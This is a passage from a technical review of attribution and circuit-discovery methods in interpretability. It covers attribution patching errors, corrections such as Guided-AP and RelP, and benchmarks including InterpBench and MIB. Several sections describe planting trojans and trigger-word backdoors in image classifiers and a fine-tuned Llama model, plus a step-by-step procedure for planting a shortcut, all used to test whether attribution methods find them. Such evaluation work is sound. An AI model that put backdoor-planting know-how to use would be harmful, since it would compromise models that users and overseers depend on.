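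Zhang and Wang later reimplemented AtP* and tested it on Pythia-410M, where it reduced the error by 34% for attention heads but by only 4% for neurons. Their test may understate how much AtP* helps in its intended use, because they scored the outputs of heads, which come after the softmax, while AtP*'s fix targets queries and keys.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from curvature at the patched component. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the final output with respect to that neuron. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

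Their correction therefore adds the curvature term for the whole network, ½δᵀHδ. The calculation needs only the product Hδ, so they don't have to store H, which would be impractical. They compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result, which gives Hδ with one extra backward pass. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

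Processing all the components together can make the estimates of their individual effects less accurate. In the fast version that the paper describes, a single product contains every component's δ, so each component's correction includes its interactions with the changes to the others. Patching one component alone involves no such interactions. In the earlier example of f = x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1, the first-order estimate of −1 for x₁ was correct, but the joint product adds +½ and changes it to −½, which is the Shapley value with the sign reversed. A researcher who wants isolated effects needs a separate product for each component, which takes more compute.

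Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The five-step version splits the patch as in the sigmoid example. "Name" stands for indirect object identification, "fact" for factual recall, and "year" for completing a range of years with a later year.

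| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, name | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2, name | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fact | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, fact | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Pythia-410M, year | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
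| GPT-2, year | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, name | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, name | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fact | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, year | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, year | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, fact | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

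The paper's prose doesn't match the table. According to the prose, the one-step correction reduces this error by 72–90% for attention heads. In the table, the correction more than doubles the error in the first row and reduces it by between 4% and 92% in the others, with a median of 28%. The 72–90% range matches a different table, which gives median errors over all components. The figures for the five most important components are more useful for finding a circuit.

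In the first row, the one-step correction overshoots, as can happen under Taylor's theorem when a patch is large. The curvature at the patch's starting point poorly predicts the curvature along the rest of the path, and the error rises from 22.34% to 47.48%. Taking five steps lowers it to 18.03%. Without exact measurements, a researcher who applied the one-step correction would have had no way of knowing that it made the scores worse.

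The correction helps least with factual recall, where large errors remain under every method. Integrated gradients with ten steps still has errors of 32–64% there, which is odd because Zhang and Wang average the gradient along the path of one head at a time, and that average should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. For the task in the first row of their table, they report a higher error with 35 steps (18.47%) than with ten (17.26%), so coarse steps alone seem unlikely to explain the remaining error. The paper's claim to beat integrated gradients on this task with less than a third of the compute also relies on the 35-step run. With equal compute, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction did better on the other two.

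The one-step correction has a clearer advantage in speed. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and a whole task takes about 25 days on one GPU. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours on models of this size.

Errors in attribution patching can leave an important head out of a circuit. In GPT-2, L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) belongs to the circuit found by hand for the indirect object task. Its exact effect is 0.765, which ranks 7th of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left it out. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the corrected top 20 contains the same heads as the exact top 20. The rank correlation over all 144 heads barely changes, from 0.568 to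 0.567, so a report that gave only the correlation would not show this improvement.

The reliability score for L4H11 is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. They tested that threshold on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. The threshold flagged 40% of all estimates, including 89% of the bad ones (its recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (its precision). The score is therefore useful for deciding what to measure exactly, but a flag is weak evidence that a particular estimate is wrong.

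Correcting only the flagged components saves compute, but the loss in accuracy varies. For GPT-2 on the indirect object task, a threshold of 0.1 captured 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute. With a threshold of 0.3, selective correction reduced the median error by 10% on Pythia-410M, 24% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% on Gemma-2-2B, while correcting every attention head reduced it by 72–90% in those models.

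For neurons, a simpler way to reduce the error is to score each neuron after its activation function instead of before it. Kramár and colleagues note that this choice makes no difference to exact patching, but that scoring afterwards removes one source of curvature. In Zhang and Wang's measurements on Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it. The second-order correction only reduced the 35.2% error to 11.7%, so scoring after the activation function helped more, and it took no extra compute. Attribution patching was also very accurate for sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2, where its correlation with exact effects was at least 0.9996.

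### Learning the error from a few measurements

In an October 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues use exact measurements of some components to correct the estimates for the rest. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on many errors on a single prompt having the same sign. It patches a small, representative sample of components exactly, takes the median error and adds it to every unmeasured estimate. It then uses the remaining budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

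Suppose five sampled components have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. The median, 0.02, is a sensible correction for a typical component, but correcting by the mean, 0.096, would make most of the estimates worse. In the experiments, the median worked better than the mean in all nine settings.

With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP's average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B was 17–26% lower than that of a method that spent the same running time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where the measurements covered only 1% of the neurons, the error was 14–18% lower. A sample of 32 or 64 components was enough to estimate the shift.

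The sample of patched components has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the shift from the components with the largest scores, which they had patched anyway, the error rose in eight of nine settings. On Gemma-2-9B it nearly doubled for two of the three tasks. Components with large scores have different errors from the rest, so a researcher who patches only those components learns little about the errors in the other scores.

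A second version estimates each component's average error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. This reduced the error by 75–79% on factual recall in two models but raised it by 52% on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because the earlier measurements favoured components with large scores. They also found that a lower average error did not reliably help to identify the ten most important components, so a correction can succeed by one criterion in the third step of the check and fail by another.

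### Replacing the gradient with relevance

Other methods keep the single backward pass but change its propagation rules. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total the same. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the resulting coefficients in place of the gradient in attribution patching, and needs no more passes.

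RelP treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the divisor that each layer uses to rescale its activations. It does the same for activation functions. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP holds that factor fixed, so the coefficient in the backward pass is the output divided by the input. This is the average slope between zero and x, whereas the gradient is the slope at x.

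On 100 prompt pairs for the indirect object task, RelP agreed with exact patching much better than attribution patching did for some components. The largest gain was for the outputs of the neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Gains for attention outputs were smaller. We can't tell from these correlations on one templated task whether the scores have the right size or whether RelP works as well on other behaviours.

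*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can't match leave-one-out effects, which are the effects of removing inputs one at a time. When two numbers are multiplied, this version of LRP gives each half of the relevance. For example, a network can compute y = x₁x₂x₃ as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, then y = 24, and x₁ gets 6 of the 24 in the first case and 12 in the second, even though removing x₁ has the same effect on y in both.

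| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Relevance, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any input to zero removes the whole output, so every leave-one-out effect is 24. In the first network, relevance propagation gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which it splits equally between x₁ and x₂. The second network computes the same function, but the scores of x₁ and x₃ are swapped. Some mismatch with the leave-one-out effects is unavoidable for any method whose scores add up to the output, because those effects sum to 72. Relevance propagation has the separate fault that its scores depend on the order of multiplication. Integrated gradients scores also add up to the output, but they are 8 for each input in both networks.

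You and colleagues also measured the mismatch in BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews. On one dataset, the correlation with leave-one-out effects was 0.22 when relevance passed through the attention weights and 0.52 when the method held those weights constant, as RelP does. On another dataset, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. These figures are for input words, not internal components, but they are far below 0.956. A researcher who uses RelP on a new task therefore needs to compare it with exact patching again.

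### Estimates of joint effects

Some methods disagree with single-component patching because they estimate a different quantity. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of redundancy inside attention. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. If a researcher suppresses the first position, softmax moves its weight to the second and the output stays at 1. The output falls only if the researcher suppresses both positions together.

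They prove that the gradient vanishes in such cases. Let aⱼ be the raw attention score of position j, sⱼ its weight after softmax, and gⱼ the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Then

∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If all the positions with substantial weight carry the same information, their values of g are equal and the sum is close to zero. This correctly estimates the effect of changing one score. It misleads only a researcher who wants to know what would happen if several scores changed together.

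Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, is designed to estimate the joint effect. During the backward pass, it recomputes softmax with flatter weights, so that positions carrying different information enter the sum and the gradient no longer vanishes. It also treats the rescaling divisor as a constant and halves the gradient at products of two quantities that depend on the same input. They acknowledge that GIM assumes every interacting attention score changes at once, which is not true of every patch.

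*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced EAP-IG, which also moves many components at once. It applies integrated gradients to all the edges together, so a few passes cover the whole network. Zhang and Wang point out that the scores therefore include interactions between components, unlike scores from integrated gradients along a single head's path.

The ranking of these methods depends on the test. On a public benchmark that measures how much of a model's performance circuits of different sizes recover, Edin and colleagues report an average of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM and EAP-IG were about equal. Zhang and Wang tested how well the methods estimate single-head effects. Judged by the five most important heads, GIM did worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings. In a smaller comparison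 over all the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error by 41%.

Zhang and Wang also ran their five-step correction on six settings of the circuit benchmark, and it beat EAP-IG on both measures in five of them. GIM had larger errors on individual heads than this correction, yet its published results for performance recovered, which come from separate runs, are equal or higher in all six settings. Error against exact patching is the right criterion for choosing an estimator of the effect of patching one head, but a researcher who needs a working circuit has to test the circuit itself.

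## Testing attribution methods on models whose workings are known

Exact patching can show that a score misestimates a component's effect, but not whether the top-ranked components make up the mechanism, because nobody knows the mechanism of an ordinary trained model. So researchers also test attribution methods on models they have built or altered themselves. The strength of such a test depends on how they made the model. Researchers who write every weight by hand know the whole computation, but those who plant a shortcut in the training data still have to show that the model learned to use it.

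### Hand-written weights

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small networks so that each has one known behaviour, such as adding up its inputs or ignoring one input when another is present. For most of these networks, they also worked out what each input's score should be by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. They graded attribution methods by mean squared error against those scores, so 0 is perfect. In the table, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) and LIME both fit a linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs.

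| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting inputs | Interacting inputs | Meaningful zero | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

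Every method in the table handles a weighted sum, but each fails on at least one of the other networks. For example, the "meaningful zero" network depends on an input whose value is 0, as a medical model might depend on a heart rate of zero. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by that zero, so it always gives the input a score of zero.

The conflict network shows a subtler failure. Suppose a unit outputs ReLU(x − 10c), with x = 3 and c = 1. Without c the output would be 3, but c lowers the unit's input to −7, so both the output and the gradient are 0. Gradient times input therefore gives 0 to both x and c. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline does too, because the unit stays off along the whole path. The Shapley values are 1.5 for x and −1.5 for c, because their calculation includes the output when c is absent.

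Even when a model's weights are written by hand, the benchmark's designer has to choose which causal quantity counts as the true attribution. Suppose the output is x when c = 0 and 2x when c = 1. With x = 3 and c = 1, setting x to zero lowers the output by 6, but the Shapley value of x is 4.5, the average of its contributions when c = 0 (3) and when c = 1 (6). If the benchmark uses 6 as the correct answer, it will count an exact Shapley calculation as wrong. Some of the Shapley methods' errors on interacting inputs may come from this difference in definition.

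The benchmark also exposed a bug in Captum, a popular code library. One of the networks has inputs that add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. But Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its value on a baseline input, gave these inputs large scores. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong case. Implementing the step as the original DeepLIFT paper describes reduced the average error from 62.9 to 0.

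### Transformers built around a circuit

Researchers can use these small networks to test scores for inputs. To test scores for internal components, they can use Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The circuit is then known exactly. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers differ greatly from trained ones. Most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero, and its features never share dimensions, though features in trained models are thought to.

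InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow a given circuit. Training starts by matching each node of the circuit to a component of the transformer. It then patches a node in the circuit, using its value from another input, and patches the matching component in the same way. The interchange loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

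interchange loss = Loss(circuit's output after patching a node, transformer's output after patching the matching component)

This loss isn't enough, because it only involves patching components inside the circuit. Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2 and the transformer's output is A + B + C, where A = 3x + 2 is the only component in the circuit, B = x and C = −x. If the input is x = 1 and we patch A with its value at x = 2, the output changes from 5 to 8, which matches the circuit's output. B and C also affect the output, but this test misses them because their effects cancel. Patching B alone in the same way changes the output from 5 to 6.

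Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss. It patches components outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct output y:

strictness loss = Loss(y, transformer's output after patching a component outside the circuit)

The main 16 models were trained until patching components inside or outside the circuit always gave the right output on validation data. Without the strictness loss, some components outside the circuit kept large effects. The guarantee applies only to inputs like those used in training, and a component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant.

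The InterpBench models were realistic enough to be useful. When the components that ACDC rejected were ablated on 11 tasks, these models responded more like ordinary trained models than compiled models did. ACDC clearly outperformed a discovery method that learns which whole components to keep. EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to edges, was strongly competitive with ACDC, but plain attribution patching did poorly.

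The gap is less clear in later results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports InterpBench results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, which is 0.5 for guessing. Attribution patching got 0.73 with values from a contrasting input and 0.78 with mean values. The two versions of EAP-IG got 0.71 and 0.81, so the result depends as much on the version as on the method. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what each part of a circuit does.

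### Inputs that cannot affect the output

Researchers can also make certain that part of an input doesn't affect a trained network's output by cutting the connections between them. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele did this with image classifiers in a test called DiFull. They arranged four images in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each one through the network separately, and gave each its own classification output. The output for the top-left image therefore can't depend on the other three images, so any attribution to them for that output is wrong.

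The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell:

localisation = positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores ¼. Rao and colleagues put images of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, even when the model didn't use it.

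Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, failed in this way. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions in a layer, then multiplies the channel's activation at every position by that average. Suppose a "dog" channel has a gradient of 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three, for an average of ¼. If the channel is equally active on the dog in the top-left cell and the dog in another cell, both get equal credit, although only the first could have affected the output. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, gave noisy maps because irrelevant pixels get credit when the same mask leaves them and relevant pixels visible.

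Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on DiFull, but this was almost guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not show which pixels inside the correct cell mattered. When they left the grid connected, the same methods produced noisy maps at the input layer, with nearly as much positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside. That result is harder to interpret because the other images can affect the output of a connected network.

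### Planted shortcuts and bugs

Most networks that people want to explain learn their weights from data, and researchers usually get partial ground truth about them by altering that data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, which shows that it had learned to use the background.

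The attribution methods did highlight the background. Adebayo and colleagues measured this by the visual similarity of each map to a reference map, with 1 meaning identical. The first reference gave all the credit to the background rather than the animal. The second weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the background alone. Most of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the first reference, and all scored at least 0.78 on the second. But SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, scored below 0.08 on the first and at least 0.89 on the second. The second reference is easier to match because it comes partly from the method being tested.

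The 97% figure shows that the background was enough for the network to choose a class. The first reference is based on the assumption that the network ignored the animal, but a network that could use either cue would also pass the background test. Testing birds against bamboo would help settle this, because the animal and the background would then indicate different classes.

Other bugs were harder to find with attribution maps. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for mislabelled images were close to those from a model trained on the correct labels (similarities of 0.73 to 0.99). Some methods' maps barely changed when the researchers reset the weights of the upper layers. Maps for images unlike the training data could also look normal.

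They also asked 54 people to use attribution maps to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models, even though the method had highlighted the planted background. Participants rejected models with wrong labels more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

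### Trojans and the blank image

A trojan is a planted response to a specific trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, including one that makes it label images with a smiley patch as bullfrogs. They altered only one training image in 3,000 for each patch trojan. Adding the patches to new images produced the intended label 92–98% of the time, so the model clearly used them. The trojans triggered by naturally occurring objects, such as forks, worked only 31–43% of the time and would make poorer ground truth.

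Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods on images containing a patch and compared each map with the patch's location. When they measured the match by correlation, most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. When they used the average difference per pixel instead, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map of zeros. The exception was a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus had published a decade earlier.

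A map can have a higher average error than a blank one and still be useful. The patches measured 64 × 64 pixels on images of 224 × 224, or 8.2% of the area. If the true map is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, a blank map has an average error of 0.082. A map that is 1 on the whole patch and 0.1 everywhere else has a higher average error, 0.092, although anyone looking at it would find the patch at once. A map can also draw attention to the trigger without covering all of it.

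However, even a map that marks only one pixel of the patch would beat the blank map, so the result shows that the methods spread a lot of attribution over the rest of the image. It doesn't show that a person using the maps would miss the trigger. Testing that would take a user study like the one Adebayo and colleagues ran.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a particular trigger word appears in the prompt. A second version responded to the word more reliably but performed worse on other tasks. An attribution method's score is the share of attribution it assigns to the trigger word.

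| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both versions, but their scores differ enormously. Removing words was perfect on the reliable version and nearly useless on the first, probably because of the model rather than the method. If the first version often ignores the trigger, a faithful method should often attribute little to it. Integrated gradients did badly even on the reliable version. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because its path between two words passes through points that correspond to no word.

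### Words removed and words added

In all these trigger tests, researchers add something to the input and check whether the method finds it. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) also tested removal, using sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. They trained classifiers on the features to predict whether a film review is positive, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

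They then built 100 minimal pairs of sentences using the two kinds of edit, removal and insertion. For removal, they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence. For insertion, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. The ground truth was the set of features whose activation changed, and the task was to rank those features above randomly chosen ones.

| Edit | AUROC, SHAP on the edited sentence | AUROC, SHAP averaged over many sentences | Edits that moved the model's output the expected way |
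|---|---|---|---|
| Word removed | 0.520 | 0.509 | 77% |
| Word inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 70% |

SHAP did little better than guessing for removed words, even though the language model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to stand out.

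The gap can't be due only to SHAP having little to score once a deleted word's feature is inactive. The averaged scores don't depend on which sentence is edited, yet they show the same asymmetry, so the two kinds of edit must have changed different sorts of feature. The inserted clause also changes more than one word and comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the researchers read the activations. Some of the gap may therefore exist because insertion is an easier test, not because of a general difference between presence and absence.

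A low attribution score is poor evidence that a model doesn't depend on something. Even a method that finds every planted trigger may fail when the prediction depends on something being absent from the input, such as a warning in a medical note.

The study also compared scores with the effect of increasing each feature in the language model. For the more complex of the two classifiers, three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Agreement between methods therefore can't replace an intervention. The low correlations are only partly evidence against the methods, though, because the scores explain a separate classifier and the language model may not use the same features.

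### Standings on trained language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, tests circuit discovery on four trained language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models. MIB instead replaces everything outside a proposed circuit with values from a contrasting input and measures how much of the behaviour survives. For a circuit C, a full model N and an output measure m such as the logit difference,

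f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model on this measure.

MIB computes f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and derives two scores from the curve. The performance score (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The distance score (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit that omits components working against the right answer can have an f of 2, which raises the performance score but worsens the distance score. The distance score is the better choice for explaining what the full model does.

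Arad and colleagues published the full standings in November 2025, after a competition where three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. The table covers the three settings in which the best ensemble was entered. "Name" stands for indirect object identification, and "choice" for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects.

| Method | Performance: GPT-2 name / Qwen name / Qwen choice | Distance: GPT-2 name / Qwen name / Qwen choice |
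|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.20 / 0.26 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.15 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, path over inputs | 1.85 / 1.63 / 1.16 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, path over activations | 1.82 / 1.63 / 0.77 | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 1.88 / 1.19 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Stable-edge selection | 1.89 / 1.71 / 1.04 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.08 |

The two scores must come from different circuits, because a curve with an area of 2.43 can't be only 0.03 away from 1. The hybrid ensemble, which led on performance, averages the three attribution methods in the table with a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Stable-edge selection, which recomputes the scores on resampled data and discards edges whose scores keep changing sign, did especially well on distance. But it isn't always best. With Llama on the multiple-choice task, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain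 attribution patching.

In newer comparisons, the winner still depends on the choice of score. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its own method, JunTaLearner, with MAttr on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr has the higher performance score, mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model. JunTaLearner does far better on distance, with a total of 9.1 against MAttr's 1.0, where a perfect result on all 12 combinations would total 12. These circuits consist of whole attention heads and neuron layers, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that MIB's components are much larger than single neurons, so a good result there doesn't show that a method can pick out the right neurons.

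### Passing on built models and failing on trained ones

MIB includes InterpBench, so it can be used to compare rankings on built and trained models. On InterpBench, attribution patching did better with mean values (0.78) than with values from a contrasting input (0.73). On the trained models, the contrasting input gave the better distance score in all 11 combinations of model and task, sometimes by a wide margin. A researcher who had chosen between them using the built models would have picked the one that did worse on the trained models. Part of the reversal comes from MIB's test on trained models, which itself uses contrasting inputs and so favours a method that does the same.

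Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary network for each of their hand-written ones. One of their tests measures how much the scores change when the input changes very slightly. It doesn't require knowing the correct scores, so it is a fair test of both kinds of network. For integrated gradients, this instability was 1.9 on the hand-written networks and 17.9 on the trained ones. For gradient times input, it rose from 1.9 to 96.6, and for Shapley value sampling only from 0.8 to 1.0.

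A method can also look worse on a built model than it would on a trained one. On conflicting inputs, the error of integrated gradients was 0.175 on the hand-written networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so the gradient rarely vanishes completely. A failure on a built model is still useful because it identifies a mechanism that the method can't handle, though trained models may not contain that mechanism.

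### When the ground truth is wrong

Gupta and colleagues say that hand-found circuits take a lot of work to produce and may be unreliable as a standard for grading circuit discovery methods. If the people who traced a circuit missed a backup attention head, a method that finds it is scored as making an error. For indirect object identification, Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark, InterpBench, by training a new model to follow a simplified version of the published circuit. That circuit is correct for the new model even if it is wrong for GPT-2.

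Ground truth taken from the data is even weaker. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) placed geometric shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class, and treated the whole shape as the correct map. The models reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes. But a model might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map would then score lower for leaving out the rest.

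In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated tables of data in which only five or six of 20 columns determine the label, and counted any attribution to the other columns as an error. He left out misclassified examples because the model may have used other columns there, but it may have used them for correct predictions too. His networks reached 100% accuracy on training data with noisy labels, but only about 85% on new data for the two harder tasks. They had memorised noise, and if they used the irrelevant columns to do it, some attribution to those columns is accurate. Katakam's own method scored best on this measure. It filters out gradient directions that are weak across the training set, and the benchmark doesn't show whether this removes errors in the attributions or real dependence on noise.

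### Planting and verifying a shortcut

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by planting a shortcut in the kind of model they want to explain, and checking whether the model uses it before testing any attribution method. The steps below use an image classifier and a small patch, but a trigger word in text works the same way.

1. Choose a patch, a target class and a rule for placing the patch. Save a mask of its position in every image. Varying its colour and position and blurring its edges, as Casper and colleagues did, makes the model less likely to learn some accidental property of the patch.
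2. Fine-tune two copies of the model. For the planted copy, add the patch to a small share of the images and relabel them as the target class. For the control copy, add the patch equally often but keep the original labels. The control shows whether a method highlights the patch merely because it is conspicuous.
3. Check that accuracy on clean images has barely changed, then run the checks in the table on new images.
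4. Keep only the test images on which adding the patch changes the prediction to the target class. On the others, the model may not have used it.
5. Run the attribution methods on the logit of the target class in both copies. Measure the share of positive attribution inside the mask, and compare it with a uniform map, an edge detector and the direct effect of covering each region.

| Check | Result if the planted copy relies on the patch |
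|---|---|
| Add the patch to images of other classes | The prediction changes to the target class |
| Cover the patch with nearby background | The prediction returns to the true class |
| Put the patch on an image with no recognisable object | The model still predicts the target class |
| Repeat all three on the control copy | The patch has little effect |

If the attribution method's baseline is the same image without the patch, integrated gradients passes the test automatically, as gradient methods do on DiFull. The two images are identical outside the patch, so every pixel there gets a score of exactly zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed ran into a similar problem when they used the original sentence as the baseline for the edited one, and switched to a baseline drawn from the training data.

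A single patch tests only one kind of dependence. Planting two patches, either of which triggers the target class on its own, tests whether a method handles redundancy. To test dependence on absence, the researcher can put a mark on nearly every training image and relabel the images that lack it. The method should then highlight the place where the mark would have been, but a method that multiplies by the pixel's value will miss it if those pixels are black.

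## Tests for models whose workings are unknown

Researchers can test an attribution method on a network already in use without knowing the network's mechanism. They can change the network and check that the scores change too, or remove the inputs with the highest scores and check that the output changes. Planting a shortcut can't test the method directly on such a network, because it requires retraining the model. Most work on these tests uses image classifiers, where the pixel scores form a picture called a saliency map.

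### Randomised weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they computed a map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and computed the map again. They worked down from the output layer, block by block, and also randomised single layers. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

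In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained another network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because they gave the same maps however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the input, and Guided GradCAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map.

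For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. After several blocks were randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible and the rank correlation between absolute scores was still high. The correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

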